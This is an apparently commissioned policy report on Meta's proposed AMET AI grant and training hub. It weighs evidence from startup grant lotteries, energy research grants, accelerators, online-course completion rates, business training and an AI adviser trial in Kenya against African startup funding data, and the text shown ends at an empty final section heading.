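Nearly 24,000 Nigerians aged 40 or younger applied, about 85% of them hoping to start a new business. The organisers spent about ten minutes on each application, invited the best 6,000 applicants to a four-day course on writing a business plan, and received some 4,500 full plans. The 480 applicants with the strongest plans won grants outright. McKenzie drew the other winners at random from the next 1,841, with separate draws by region, sex, and whether the firm was new or existing. After a few disqualifications and replacements, the lottery had 729 winners and 1,112 losers.

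The size of each grant depended on what the business needed, up to 10 million naira, then about $64,000. The average was $49,000. The government paid in four instalments, and winners had to meet fairly easy targets for sales and hiring to get the last two. Nearly all of them received the full amount. The losing applicants had taken the same four-day course as the winners, so the comparison shows only the effect of giving money to people who already had some training.

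| Outcome | New firms, losers | New firms, effect of winning | Existing firms, losers | Existing firms, effect of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In business after three years | 54% | +37 points | 76% | +20 points |
| In business after five years | 53% | +24 points | 76% | +10 points |
| Average workers after three years | 3.8 | +5.2 | 5.6 | +4.4 |
| Average workers after five years | 3.8 | +2.6 | 5.2 | +3.0 |
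| Ten or more workers after three years | 11% | +23 points | 17% | +21 points |

Years are counted from the application, and worker counts include owners and casual staff. The grants made the most difference to people who had a plan but no business yet. Three years after applying, about 91% of the winners in this group were running a business, compared with 54% of those who did not win. Existing firms had less room to improve, because three-quarters of them survived without a grant.

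The gaps had narrowed by the five-year survey in 2016, Nigeria's worst economic year in three decades. McKenzie suggests that the weak economy may have held the winners back. The effect of the money might also have worn off in normal times, and one late survey isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

The evidence on profits is less clear. After three years, winners' average monthly profit was about 17% higher than losers', among both new and existing firms. But a few very profitable firms make these averages so unstable that the true difference could be zero. On measures that give such firms less weight, winners did clearly better.

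Founders reported most of these figures themselves, and a winner might exaggerate in the hope of more support. As a check, interviewers counted the people at work when they visited a business. They saw about three times as many at winners' new firms as at losers' new firms, and almost twice as many at winners' existing firms as at losers'. Losers were somewhat harder to reach for the surveys. But even if every missing loser was still in business and every missing winner had closed, winning would have raised the chance of running a business.

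The programme cost about $60 million, including $2 million for administration. McKenzie estimates that it created 7,027 jobs in the winning firms by the third year, at about $8,500 each. Nigeria may have gained fewer jobs overall, because a new poultry farm, for example, can take customers from one nearby. Winners were no more likely than losers to cut their prices, and one winner opened dry-cleaning shops in places that had few, which suggests that they weren't simply taking customers from rivals. But this evidence is indirect, because McKenzie had no detailed data on competing firms.

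### Energy research grants in the United States

The US Department of Energy gives research grants to small firms through the federal Small Business Innovation Research programme. Department officials rank the applicants in each competition, and a separate office decides how many win. A typical competition has about 11 applicants and one or two awards, which is far too few for a study. Sabrina Howell, an economist at New York University, therefore pooled competitions from 1995 to 2013, with more than 4,500 applicant firms, and used a regression discontinuity design based on the officials' rankings.

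The first grant, worth up to $150,000 by 2013, pays for about nine months of work to show that a technology can work. Howell found in *Financing Innovation* (2017) that it roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital (money from professional investors in return for shares). In an earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), that chance rose from 10% to 19%. The chance of earning any revenue rose from 52% to 63%.

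*Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) added census data on staff and pay. The first grant left a firm with about 19% more employees and about 15% more revenue than it would have had otherwise. The effects were larger for younger and smaller firms.

Winners could then apply for a second grant of up to $1 million, which had no statistically significant effect on staff, payroll, revenue or wages. There were too few applicants for a regression discontinuity, so Howell used a simpler comparison of winners and losers. That method would tend to overstate the grant's effect, which makes the lack of one more striking. But almost 40% of the first-round winners never applied for the second grant, according to *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's overview for the National Bureau of Economic Research. Many of those firms had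 already raised venture capital, so the larger grant went to a weaker group. The result therefore doesn't show that $1 million would do nothing for a promising startup.

It is uncertain whether the first grant helped firms survive. Howell found no robust effect on survival in 2014, but her NBER overview lists survival among the improvements. The evidence on investment and revenue is more consistent.

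### Cash and mentoring in Chile

In 2010, Chile's government launched Start-Up Chile, an accelerator for founders from all over the world. It gave each startup about $40,000 without taking shares, and a desk in a shared office in Santiago for six months. Two months in, participants could compete for a place in its entrepreneurship school, as Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee call it in *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (2017). Founders in the school met monthly for half an hour with staff, other founders and industry experts, and had to set goals and report on their progress. They also got introductions and publicity.

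Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee used two cut-offs. The programme usually had room for 100 startups at a time, so they compared applicants ranked on either side of that limit to measure the effect of the money and desk space. In the competition for places in the school, startups that scored at least 3.6 were much more likely to get in, so they compared startups on either side of that score to measure what the school added.

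The study found no evidence that the money and desk space alone helped startups raise funds, hire staff or survive. Participants raised money more often than rejected applicants overall, but this advantage disappeared among applicants who scored near the selection cut-off, so it may have arisen because the judges picked stronger startups.

Also attending the school raised a startup's chance of securing more funding by 21%. Average funding went from about $37,000 to $112,000, and average staff from 0.9 to 1.8 people. The school had no detectable effect on survival, perhaps because a determined founder can keep a small startup alive for years without customers or investors.

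This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Nigeria. The comparison for the school included only 276 startups, 59 of which attended, and removing a single startup made some of the results statistically insignificant. Few applicants appeared in business registers, so the researchers searched Facebook, LinkedIn and a database of startup investments, and added surveys. Only 9% of applicants answered the survey sent to all of them. Ranking above the cutoff for the main programme raised a startup's chance of taking part by only about 16 percentage points, because some winners declined and the organisers made exceptions. That makes a modest benefit from the cash hard to detect, although Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee calculate that most of their tests had enough data.

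### Why money alone helped in some places

Howell considered three ways an energy grant might attract investors. Investors could take the award as a sign of the firm's quality, the money could make the firm a better investment, or the firm could use the money to build something that proves its technology works.

An award would tell investors something about a firm's quality only if the department's officials could recognise good firms. Howell tested this using the officials' rankings, which investors never see. Higher-ranked winners were no more successful later than lower-ranked winners, and the same was true among losers. Investors therefore had little reason to treat an award as a sign of quality, though Howell does not rule out that some did. The $1 million grant did not attract more investment than the smaller one, which suggests that the extra cash was not what drew investors.

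That leaves the prototype as the most likely explanation. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that generates electricity from ocean waves, won a first grant in May 2011 to model and test its generator and mooring lines. That November it raised $1.6 million from venture investors. Its chief executive told Howell that the test results had helped, but that the award itself had not served as a certification.

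In Nigeria, too, the grants helped because winners used the money to buy equipment and stock and hire more people. Winners gained no more mentors, business contacts or self-confidence than losers, and winning made little difference to how often they got bank loans or investment. Most would-be founders who lost went without such funding, as fewer than 3% got a formal loan in any year and about as few found an investor.

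The Chilean startups were mostly internet businesses that needed little equipment, which may be why cash helped them less. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee doubt that $40,000 was too small, since relocation took only about a tenth of it. They also checked whether rejected startups had found similar help elsewhere, and found that only 2% had joined another accelerator. They think the money may have helped founders find out sooner whether their idea worked, hastening both success and failure and leaving the average effect close to zero.

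Why the school worked is less clear. Its startups got advice, deadlines, contacts and publicity together, so the study can't separate the effect of good mentoring from that of the prestige of being chosen. All of them had also received the $40,000, so the study doesn't show whether mentoring would work without money.

A grant may help most when a founder knows what to buy next but can't pay for it, like a Nigerian farmer who needs incubators or an energy company that needs a test rig. A founder who can already build an app but can't find customers may get more from introductions. This is a plausible explanation for the results, but the three programmes were very different and none of the studies tested it directly.

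### Judges, surveys and algorithms

The Nigerian competition also shows how hard it is to choose the right startups. Twenty judges from a Lagos business centre and the accounting firm PwC marked the plans against ten criteria, without seeing the applicants' names. The plans averaged 13,000 words, and each took 30 to 45 minutes to mark. In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone compared those marks with the results of more than 2,100 of the firms over three years. The marks did not predict which firms survived, hired more people, sold more or earned more.

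There were large differences between the firms for good judges to find. Among winners still in business, a firm near the top in size had 20 workers, five times as many as one near the bottom.

McKenzie and Sansone then tried to make better predictions by giving three machine learning methods 566 pieces of information about each applicant. On average, these methods did no better than simple models based on a few traits, such as age, sex and ability. According to the World Bank blog Development Impact, a short test of abstract reasoning often did as well on its own. Even the best models typically identified only about 20% of the firms that finished in the top tenth, while choosing a tenth of the firms at random would find 10% of them. McKenzie and Sansone did not have the text of the plans, so their result doesn't cover today's language models, which could read every plan in full.

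In *Identifying Gazelles*, Fafchamps and Woodruff (2016) had more success predicting business growth in Ghana. They ran a competition in Accra, Tema and Kumasi for businesses with two to 20 employees. Panels of three or four judges, mostly consultants, read each plan and then questioned the owner for 15 minutes. Of the 335 owners surveyed at the start, 141 reached a panel. The businesses that the panels ranked higher grew faster over the next two years, but a measure of the owner's ability, based on reasoning, numeracy, schooling and financial knowledge, explained more of the differences in growth than the rankings did. Combining the two gave the best predictions. The prize was management training, not cash, and had no positive effect on growth 14 months later.

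The Ghanaian judges may have done better because they met the owners. They also ranked a more varied group, since most of their applicants were recruited door to door, while the Nigerian judges saw only people who had passed a first selection. Telling a strong business from a weak one is easier than putting 2,000 fairly good plans in order.

Meta should therefore not expect much from an elaborate final round. It could reject weak applications quickly and draw the winners by lot from the rest. Judging from the Nigerian evidence, the winners would probably be nearly as good, and Meta could compare them fairly with the losers. The Nigerian organisers also liked the lottery because it made favouritism less likely. Meta might find it hard to announce winners chosen by chance, but the Nigerian government managed this by not telling applicants about the lottery.

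A startup that would succeed anyway may also benefit less from a grant than others would. Howell found the largest effects among young firms, and the Nigerian grants improved survival more for new businesses than for existing ones. If Meta again required an established audience, as it did for its American Catalyst Grants, it would probably choose startups with many users but less need for the money.

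### What $700,000 would buy

At the Nigerian average of $49,000, the AMET grant would pay for 14 awards, two for each country, with $14,000 left over. This is what they would achieve if each had the same average effect as in Nigeria:

| Who gets the 14 awards | Extra firms after three years | Extra jobs after three years | Extra firms after five years | Extra jobs after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
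| People starting a new firm | 5.2 | 73 | 3.4 | 36 |
| Owners of existing firms | 2.7 | 62 | 1.3 | 42 |

The figures are McKenzie's effects multiplied by 14. For example, winning raised a would-be founder's chance of running a business after three years by 37.3 percentage points, which is 5.2 more founders in business out of 14 (14 × 0.373). About 13 of the 14 would then be in business, but seven or eight of them would have been in business without the grant.

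McKenzie estimated that the programme cost $9,600 per job for the lottery firms alone. At that rate, Meta's $700,000 would create 73 jobs, or about ten per country.

With only 14 firms, luck could easily outweigh the average effect. If two existing firms closed because a founder fell ill or a big customer didn't pay, most of the expected gain in survival would disappear. Inflation reduces the estimate further. American prices have risen by more than 40% since the Nigerian grants began, so an award of the same value would now be about $70,000. The fund could pay for ten awards of that size, which would imply about four extra new firms and 52 extra jobs after three years.

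The effect of smaller awards is less clear. If Meta made 28 awards of $25,000, each would have to create about 2.6 jobs to match the 73 in the table. In Nigeria, firms with larger grants grew more, but the organisers set the sums according to each firm's plans, so grant size may not explain the difference. Much smaller awards can have some effect. McKenzie cites a study by Fafchamps and Quinn of a competition in Ethiopia, Tanzania and Zambia, in which 39 winners received $1,000 each. The study found more hiring in the first six months, but early hiring doesn't show that a business will last.

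Estimates based on the American energy grants are less encouraging. The fund could pay for four grants of $150,000. If each raised the chance of attracting venture capital by nine percentage points, as Howell found, the expected gain would be about a third of one extra venture-backed startup. Some of the benefit would come as higher revenue and more staff instead, but four grants are too few to count on even one clear success.

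### AI startups, glasses and a company's fund

The Nigerian results come mostly from businesses unlike the ones Meta wants. About a third of the new firms that won planned to farm, often raising poultry or catfish. Only 7% were in computing, compared with 17% of existing firms. Farms and workshops can spend a grant on equipment and modestly paid jobs. The winners' recent hires earned about $143 a month on average, so $49,000 would have covered more than 28 years of one worker's wages. If a software developer costs $2,000 a month, the same grant would cover about two years. An AI startup could use its grant well and still create far fewer jobs than one would expect from the table.

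The startups in Chile are a closer match in this respect, and cash alone had no detectable effect on them. If Meta adds mentoring or coaching, as it did in its earlier African programmes, the Chilean results give some reason to expect more from the grant. The help would probably need to be regular, with goals that founders have to report on.

A grant for a wearable project has more in common with the energy grants. The Mombasa startup could buy several pairs of glasses, test its reading app with blind users and show an investor that it works. But the firms Howell studied could then sell what they had tested. The Mombasa startup can't yet do that through ordinary channels, so investors might decline even if they like the demonstration. American startups also had access to a large venture capital market once their prototypes worked.

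Unlike Meta's grant, these three programmes were not run by companies. The Nigerian government wanted jobs, and the US energy programme takes no shares in the firms it funds and no rights to their inventions. Meta wants people to build with its own products. If the AMET grant has a licence clause like the one in the Llama contract, investors may be less willing to fund winners, which would undo some of the benefit that Howell found.

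Research on American universities points to a similar risk. Howell and her colleagues found that when researchers lost federal funding, their chance of founding a high-technology startup fell by almost half and their chance of being named on a patent doubled. They attribute this partly to a shift towards company funding, which often comes with contracts that give the company control of the results. The study covers university researchers rather than startup founders, but founders may also sign away control in return for money.

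How narrowly a fund defines what it supports may also matter. The US Air Force runs two types of competition for small firms. In one, it asks for something specific, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft, and in the other, firms can propose anything they think the Air Force needs. Howell and three colleagues found that winning an open competition made venture investment, patents and military use of the technology more likely, while winning a narrow one had no measurable effect. Part of the difference arose because the open competitions attracted newer kinds of firms, but open awards also had larger effects among firms that had entered both types.

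The AMET grant may fall between the two. Founders seem free to choose the problem, such as crop disease or reading for blind people, but perhaps not the tools. A requirement to use Meta's glasses would exclude a startup whose customers would be better off with a phone app, or lead it to build a glasses version just to qualify.

The way Meta pays could matter too. The Nigerian government paid in instalments over more than a year, while Meta paid its Llama grants as lump sums. McKenzie could not tell whether a single payment would have worked as well. A lump sum would let a startup buy expensive equipment at once, but instalments may keep founders from spending the money too quickly.

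## What studies of online courses and business training found

The grant could pay for between three and 140 awards, while Meta wants the hub to reach more than five million people. Even a small benefit per person could add up to more than the grant's total benefit. But Camara describes the target as people reached, and only some of them will enrol in a course, fewer will finish it, and fewer still will work differently afterwards.

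### How many people finish a free online course

Much of the evidence comes from massive open online courses (MOOCs), which became popular in 2012 when universities put lectures and automatically marked tests online for anyone to take. In *The MOOC Pivot*, Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019) analysed nearly six years of these courses from Harvard and MIT, covering 12.67 million registrations by 5.63 million people.

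On average, 52% of the people who registered for a course never opened it. In 2017–18, only 3.1% of those who opened a course passed it, down from 5.9% three years earlier, so the universities' experience and investment had not improved the rate. Those who passed made up about 1.8% of all registrations that year.

Some people who enrol in online courses never mean to finish, such as a shop owner who only wants to watch one lecture on pricing. Reich (2014) surveyed students in nine Harvard courses and found that 22% of those who intended to finish earned a certificate, compared with 6% of those who only planned to browse. In the larger data for 2017–18, about 15% of those who intended to finish did so.

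People who paid for a certificate were much more likely to finish, and 46% did. Paying may give people a reason to continue, though those who pay are probably more motivated from the start. A fee would exclude many of the people a hub like Meta's could help most.

The hub's learners may find it harder to finish a course than the average MOOC student does. In 2017–18, learners in the most developed countries earned 15 paid certificates per 1,000 registrations, compared with about seven in medium-developed countries and about five in the least developed. At the time, the United Nations placed Saudi Arabia and the Emirates in the top group, Egypt, Kenya and South Africa in the medium group, and Nigeria in the lowest. Part of the gap must come from the price of the certificate, so the gap would probably be smaller on a free platform.

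### How many of five million would finish

The number depends on what Meta counts towards its target. This is what the Harvard and MIT completion rates would mean for five million people, if each took one course:

| Who counts towards the five million | Completion rate | People who would finish |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who registers for a course | 1.8% | About 90,000 |
| Everyone who opens a course | 3.1% | About 157,000 |
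| Everyone who opens a course, at the 2014–15 rate | 5.9% | About 296,000 |
| Only people who intend to finish | 15.4% | About 771,000 |

The last row is unrealistic because Meta would have to exclude everyone who was merely curious. If Meta counts every visitor to the hub, and one in ten of them registers, about 9,000 people would finish.

The Harvard and MIT students registered for more than two courses each on average. If the hub's learners did the same, the first row would rise to about 200,000 completed courses, but some people would finish several. A reasonable guess is therefore 100,000 to 200,000 finishers, or 2% to 4% of the target.

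That guess assumes courses as long as university courses. Many more people would finish a 20-minute lesson on asking a chatbot better questions, but they would learn less. Meta could report a million completions of such lessons without teaching many people to build software.

Getting people to visit should be easier. Harvard and MIT took almost six years to attract 5.63 million learners, but Meta can advertise to its own users on Facebook and Instagram. Keeping them is harder, as only 12% of the 1.1 million people who started with Harvard and MIT in 2015–16 took another course the next year. If Meta hopes that beginners will move on from AI Literacy to the AI Academy track, it should expect most of them not to continue.

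### What business training does for profits

Finishing a course doesn't necessarily make anyone better off. The best overview of whether training helps small businesses in developing countries is McKenzie's 2021 review, *Small Business Training to Improve Management Practices in Developing Countries*. McKenzie pooled the randomised trials and found that training raised sales and profits by an average of 5% to 10%. Most early trials had found no clear effect on either, and many people had concluded that training didn't work, but most of the individual trials were too small to detect an effect of that size.

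A gain of 5% to 10% is useful but modest. Small business owners in a Kenyan trial described below earned about 19,550 shillings (roughly $120) a month, so a gain of that size would add $6 to $12. The courses McKenzie reviewed were mostly taught in person, and an owner working through videos alone may gain less.

The content of a course can matter a great deal. Campos and colleagues (2017), in *Teaching Personal Initiative Beats Traditional Training in Boosting Small Business in West Africa*, randomly assigned 1,500 small business owners in Togo to three groups of 500. One group took a standard course in subjects such as accounting and marketing. Another learned personal initiative, which meant looking for opportunities before competitors did, setting goals, planning for obstacles and carrying on after setbacks. The third group received no training.

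Over the next two years or so, personal initiative training raised profits by 30%. The standard course raised them by 11%, which could have been due to chance. Both courses had about four weeks of classes and then four months of monthly visits from a trainer, so neither teaching time nor visits can explain the difference. Initiative training may lead an owner to sell something new, whereas bookkeeping lessons help her measure the business she already has. Other attempts to improve on standard training, including some based on psychology, had considerably varied results in McKenzie's review, so Meta couldn't count on a 30% gain from copying the course, especially without trainers.

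### An AI adviser for Kenyan business owners

An AI assistant could do some of a trainer's work at very little cost per person. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested this with 640 small business owners in Kenya. About two-thirds of them sold food or clothing or worked in farming. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year.

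A lottery gave 322 owners free, unlimited use of an assistant on WhatsApp. The other 318 got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. Both groups received regular reminders to use what they had been given. The trial's 2024 working paper explained that owners rarely use such guides, so the guides served as a placebo. If attention from researchers made people try harder, it would do so in both groups.

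The assistant ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The researchers instructed it to give practical advice to Kenyan owners with little money. If an owner asked how to raise funds, it would suggest a *chama*, an informal savings group, instead of venture capital. The assistant answered each question with three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a number to learn more about one of them.

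The researchers surveyed the owners three times before the lottery and four times in the two months after it. On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue or profits. Monthly profits afterwards averaged 25,987 shillings among owners with the assistant and 25,699 among the others, a difference of about 1%.

The average combined opposite results for stronger and weaker businesses, which the researchers had planned in advance to compare. Businesses above the median before the trial did over 15% better with the assistant than without it, while those below the median did nearly 10% worse. The evidence for the harm is firmer than the evidence for the benefit. Otis and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 for the stronger businesses, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the assistant had no effect on them.

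### Why the weaker businesses did worse

In an early draft from February 2024, the researchers suggested that weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems. After analysing more of the data, they found that both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but carried out different parts of it.

Among weaker owners, 53% of those with the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising when describing changes to their business, compared with 41% of those without it. Stronger owners more often found something specific to their trade, such as another source of power during blackouts or a car wash detergent that customers wanted. One poultry seller bought better chicks on the assistant's advice and reported selling them for 250 to 300 shillings each, up from 150.

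A discount is easy to introduce but can greatly reduce profit. A shop that buys a bag for 900 shillings and sells it for 1,000 makes 100 shillings. If the owner takes 5% off the price, she makes only 50 and has to sell twice as many bags to earn as much as before.

But discounts and advertising can't be bad for every business. Among stronger owners without the assistant, 55% mentioned them, a higher share than in either group of weaker owners. Discounts and advertising may help a shop with healthy margins but hurt one that barely covers its costs. The trial can't confirm this, because owners were given the assistant by lottery but chose for themselves which advice to follow.

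*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), the researchers' article for managers, concludes that weaker owners lacked the judgement to filter out generic or misleading advice. This is a warning for the hub's AI Literacy and AI for SMEs tracks. Before they started, the owners in the trial learned that the assistant could be wrong and that they should describe their business in detail and think carefully about which advice to follow. A beginner's course in AI would probably teach much the same, and it did not protect the weaker businesses. Owners who already used ChatGPT every week did not get detectably different results from the assistant than other owners.

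A course for small businesses may therefore need to spend as much time on margins and cash flow as on AI. An owner who can work out what a discount will cost is better able to reject bad advice from a chatbot or a person.

The results might be different today. Models have improved greatly since 2023, and a current one could ask about an owner's costs before suggesting a lower price. Two months is also a short time for a new product to become profitable, and an owner may lose money on a discount at first but keep the customers. Repeating the trial with a current model and a longer follow-up would be more useful to Meta than another survey of how many people use AI.

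### Learning with AI in classrooms

Two trials with students had more encouraging results, but neither measured profits. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), entrepreneurship students who practised with the AI tool Vantage scored 67.6% on their final business plans, compared with 60.5% for those who did not. The comparison included only 52 students, 16 of them without the tool, and the difference was barely statistically significant. A better plan also may not lead to a better business. In Nigeria's business plan competition, the judges' marks did not predict which firms survived or grew.

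In the other trial, De Simone and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, studied a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which secondary school students used Microsoft's Copilot to learn English with guidance from teachers. Students who were offered the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. This is good evidence that young Nigerians can learn with AI under supervision, but it provides little evidence about how well adults would learn alone on their phones after work.

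### What the hub has in common with effective programmes

The programmes that worked best gave people regular contact with someone who expected them to act. In Togo, a trainer came to the business. In Chile, the startups that had monthly meetings and goals to report on raised more money. The Nigerian students had a teacher. By contrast, the Kenyan owners who got written guides had only reminders, and almost none mentioned the guides when they described what they had changed.

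The hub's three tracks are a start, because a developer and a market trader need different lessons. It is unknown whether the hub also offers coaching, deadlines, exercises based on the learner's own business, or follow-up after a course. Meta has used some of these in its academies.

An AI tutor is the obvious substitute for live teaching when there are millions of learners, and the Kenyan trial suggests that people would use one. Nearly nine in ten owners with access to the assistant asked it at least one question, whereas about half of MOOC registrants never open the course. The owners were unusually persistent, since they had to complete three surveys to enter the trial, but many people may still find it easier to send a question on WhatsApp than to start an eight-week course.

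### Cost and access

The best argument for the hub is that each additional learner costs Meta almost nothing. The training in Togo cost roughly $750 per owner, so teaching five million people that way would cost about $3.75 billion. The hub could do some good even if Meta spent only a tiny fraction of that on it.

A course that costs less per person can still cost more for the same results. If Meta spent $5 million on the hub and 90,000 people finished a course, the cost would be about $56 per finisher. The same money would pay for personal initiative training for about 6,700 business owners. If that training raised their profits by 30%, the hub would match the total gain if about 20,000 learners with similar businesses raised theirs by 10%. That is more than one in five finishers, many of whom will be students or employees with no business. The hub could still do more good by helping people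 find better jobs, which this comparison leaves out.

The hub could also reach people whom pitch contests and bootcamps in Nairobi or Lagos miss. Only 21% of the owners in the Kenyan trial lived in Nairobi. Researchers found the rest across the country through Facebook advertisements, and the assistant worked the same way in Kakamega as in Nairobi. The researchers chose WhatsApp partly because nearly 90% of Kenyans use it and its messages cost less than ordinary texts. Short written lessons on WhatsApp would probably reach more people in small towns than videos, which use far more mobile data.

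With so many learners, Meta could also test what works. For example, it could invite business owners to apply for a weekly call with a mentor, choose 2,000 applicants at random and compare their profits a year later with those of 2,000 applicants who were not chosen. If profits varied as much as they did in Kenya, a trial of that size could detect a gain of about 10%.

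## How the sum compares with startup funding, and what Meta gains

African startups raised between $3.2 billion and $4.1 billion in 2025, depending on the source. *African start-up funding rebounds in 2025* (Cuvellier Giacomelli, 2026) gives the lowest figure, which comes from the database Africa: The Big Deal. The research firm Briter counted $3.8 billion, according to allAfrica's *Africa Investment Report Shows Uneven Recovery After Market Reset* (2026). The highest figure comes from *2025 Africa Tech Venture Capital* by Partech, an investment company that itself funds African startups.

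| Provider | What it counts | Total for 2025 | Share of Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa: The Big Deal | Shares, loans and grants of at least $100,000 | $3.2 billion | 82% |
| Briter | Funding that companies disclosed | $3.8 billion | 84% |
| Partech | Shares and loans for technology companies, with share purchases counted from $200,000 | $4.1 billion | 72% |

The four countries that receive most of this money are also the four African countries in Meta's grant. Finding an investor is usually harder in the other 50, and 26 of them had no deal above $100,000 in 2025. The four are less dominant in small deals, with 56% of the rounds between $100,000 and $1 million compared with 81% of those above $10 million.

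Africa: The Big Deal recorded $2.16 billion in startup funding in the first nine months of 2026, 4% less than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Africa* (2026). Nigeria ($635 million), Egypt ($445 million), Kenya ($201 million) and South Africa ($182 million) together received 68% of the total. Much of the rest went to one electric motorcycle company, Spiro, so the four countries' lower share doesn't mean that investors have spread out across the continent.

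Briter's *Africa Venture Pulse* (2026) reports $3.3 billion in startup funding for the first six months of 2026, far more than the $1.36 billion that Africa: The Big Deal counted for the same period. Two deals account for about two-thirds of the gap. *Africa's Startup Spring* (2026) lists $950 million for Zipline, an American company that delivers medical supplies by drone, and a $330 million debt package for the financial technology company Optasia. Neither is among the largest deals listed by Africa: The Big Deal, although both were bigger than any deal on that list.

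Even by the lowest count, African startups raised $700,000 roughly every two hours in 2025. The AMET grant can't noticeably change a market of that size, and part of it will go to startups outside Africa. It could still matter to young companies, which receive little of the billions raised.

### A typical first investment

Partech puts the average seed round in 2025 at $1.7 million. A seed round is usually a startup's first investment from professional investors. The whole AMET fund would cover about two-fifths of one such round. But that average overstates what most founders start with, because it leaves out deals below $200,000.

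Many founders first turn to angel investors, who are individuals investing their own money. TechEconomy reported that more than 90% of individual angels in Africa invest less than $25,000, up from 76% a year earlier. A startup can get stuck if it needs more money than an angel will offer but less than a venture fund wants to invest. In *Why raising $50,000 may be harder than $10 million*, Ndege (2026) calls this one of the strangest realities of African business.

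The number of African startups that raised between $100,000 and $1 million fell 44%, from 179 in the second half of 2025 to 100 in the first half of 2026, according to Cuvellier Giacomelli (2026) in *African start-up funding holds steady YoY in H1 2026*. The third quarter was better, and the total for the first nine months of 2026 was 171, down 22% from 220 a year earlier. TechCabal reported in *African Startup Funding Hits $2.1 Billion in 2026* (2026) that founders at this stage increasingly rely on government grants, fellowships and small cryptocurrency-related investments.

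An award of $25,000 to $100,000 would therefore go where money is scarcest, though it might not appear in the statistics. If Meta made 28 awards of $25,000, each would be too small for Africa: The Big Deal to count, so its totals would omit the entire fund.

### The share that goes to AI companies

Companies whose main product is AI took less than 2% of African startup funding in the first half of 2026, according to a figure Vota attributes to Grégoire de Padirac, chief executive of the investor Digital Africa. Total funding was $1.36 billion, so these companies raised at most $27 million, and the $700,000 AMET grant would equal at least 2.6% of what they raised. Vota also reported that startups across the continent raised only $14 million in AI deals in the second quarter of 2025, an especially weak quarter. The grant would have been 5% of that amount.

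The 2% figure may understate the size of African AI. Partech points out that a lender using AI to decide who gets a loan is usually classed as a financial company, and a clinic's diagnostic software as health technology. A startup that diagnoses crop disease from photographs could likewise be classed under agriculture. Partech profits if people think well of African startups, but the classification problem is real and makes any single percentage for AI unreliable.

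The grant looks even smaller beside global startup funding. AI companies took about half of the $405 billion in venture capital invested in startups worldwide in 2025, according to Partech, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone took 14% of the total. The Mombasa team needs far less money than those companies, which were paying for enormous data centres, because its project requires only a Swahili voice and blind people to test it.

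### Competitors in the Gulf and Türkiye

African applicants may have to compete with startups from richer markets. In September 2026, startups in the Middle East and North Africa raised $1.1 billion in 73 deals, with much of the money going to Saudi financial technology companies, according to allAfrica's *MENA Startup Funding Hits $1.1b in September Led By Fintech Deals* (2026). The average deal was about $15 million.

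One month is a poor guide, because the total was almost three times August's but 68% below September 2025's. Even August's roughly $375 million, though, exceeded the $240 million or so that African startups raised in an average month of 2026. Adding the two regions' totals would count Egypt twice, since it belongs to both.

Regional totals for the Middle East usually exclude Türkiye, which has its own startup industry. In 2020, the American company Zynga agreed to pay $1.8 billion for Peak, an Istanbul games studio. Sales like that leave a city with experienced developers and founders who have money to invest in new companies. Turkish applicants could benefit from both.

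If judges rank all applications in one list, a team in Riyadh or Istanbul with paid engineers and a polished demonstration will have an advantage over a team in Mombasa that better understands what blind Kenyans need. Setting aside a separate sum for each country would reduce that advantage, as would giving the plan more weight than the prototype.

A startup's eligibility could also depend on where it is registered. Companies incorporated in the United States and the Emirates accounted for about half of the African funding that Briter counted in early 2026. Spiro, for example, has an important operational base in Nairobi but its headquarters in Dubai. If Meta required local incorporation, as it did in its American competition, it could exclude a Lagos startup with an American parent and treat one with a Dubai parent as Emirati.

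### Other offers to African AI projects

Founders could also apply to several other programmes in 2026. Vota described four, all of which had closed to applicants by the end of September.

| Programme | What it gives | Does the organiser take shares? |
|---|---|---|
| MEST, a technology school in Accra | Seven months of residential training, four more months of support for the strongest teams, and up to $100,000 for selected ones | Probably, since the money is an investment |
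| LINGUA Africa, a Microsoft programme for African languages | Up to $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in computing credits | No, it gives grants |
| Askya AI Growth Platform | Six weeks of coaching and computing for ten startups, and possibly up to $200,000 for one of them | Probably, if it invests |
| Google Africa Applied AI Lab in Accra | Early access to Google's models, mentoring and help with sales, with no guaranteed cash | Not for taking part, but investors may make offers |

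LINGUA Africa is the most similar to Meta's grant and the most generous. Its largest award, for testing language technology in areas such as health or farming, could be worth $650,000 in cash and credits, nearly as much as the whole AMET fund. It also offered up to $50,000 in cash for collecting language data and up to $100,000 for building models or tools, with matching amounts of computing credits. According to Vota, every project must contribute something under an open licence. The Mombasa startup could have used such a grant to record Swahili speech, but competitors could then have used the recordings too.

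MEST suits people who don't have a company yet. Applicants had to be West or East African citizens aged 21 to 35, which rules out Egyptians and South Africans, and they had to leave home for most of a year. Askya required a working product with a paying customer or an active pilot, but participating founders could stay at home and give three to six hours a week. Only one of the ten startups could expect an investment, so the other nine would benefit only from the coaching and computing.

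Google's lab brings outside developers to the company's technology, which Meta also seems to want from its fund. Vota describes the lab as "not a grant program". A founder who gets early access to a new Google model may build something that nobody else can offer yet, but still has to cover expenses. Meta's offer looks better for a founder who is short of cash, though Google's may suit one who already has investors.

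The AMET grant's advantage over most of these is that it gives cash without taking shares, if it is in fact a grant. Whether it is a better deal than LINGUA Africa depends on the size of the awards and what Meta asks for in return.

### What a small team costs for a year

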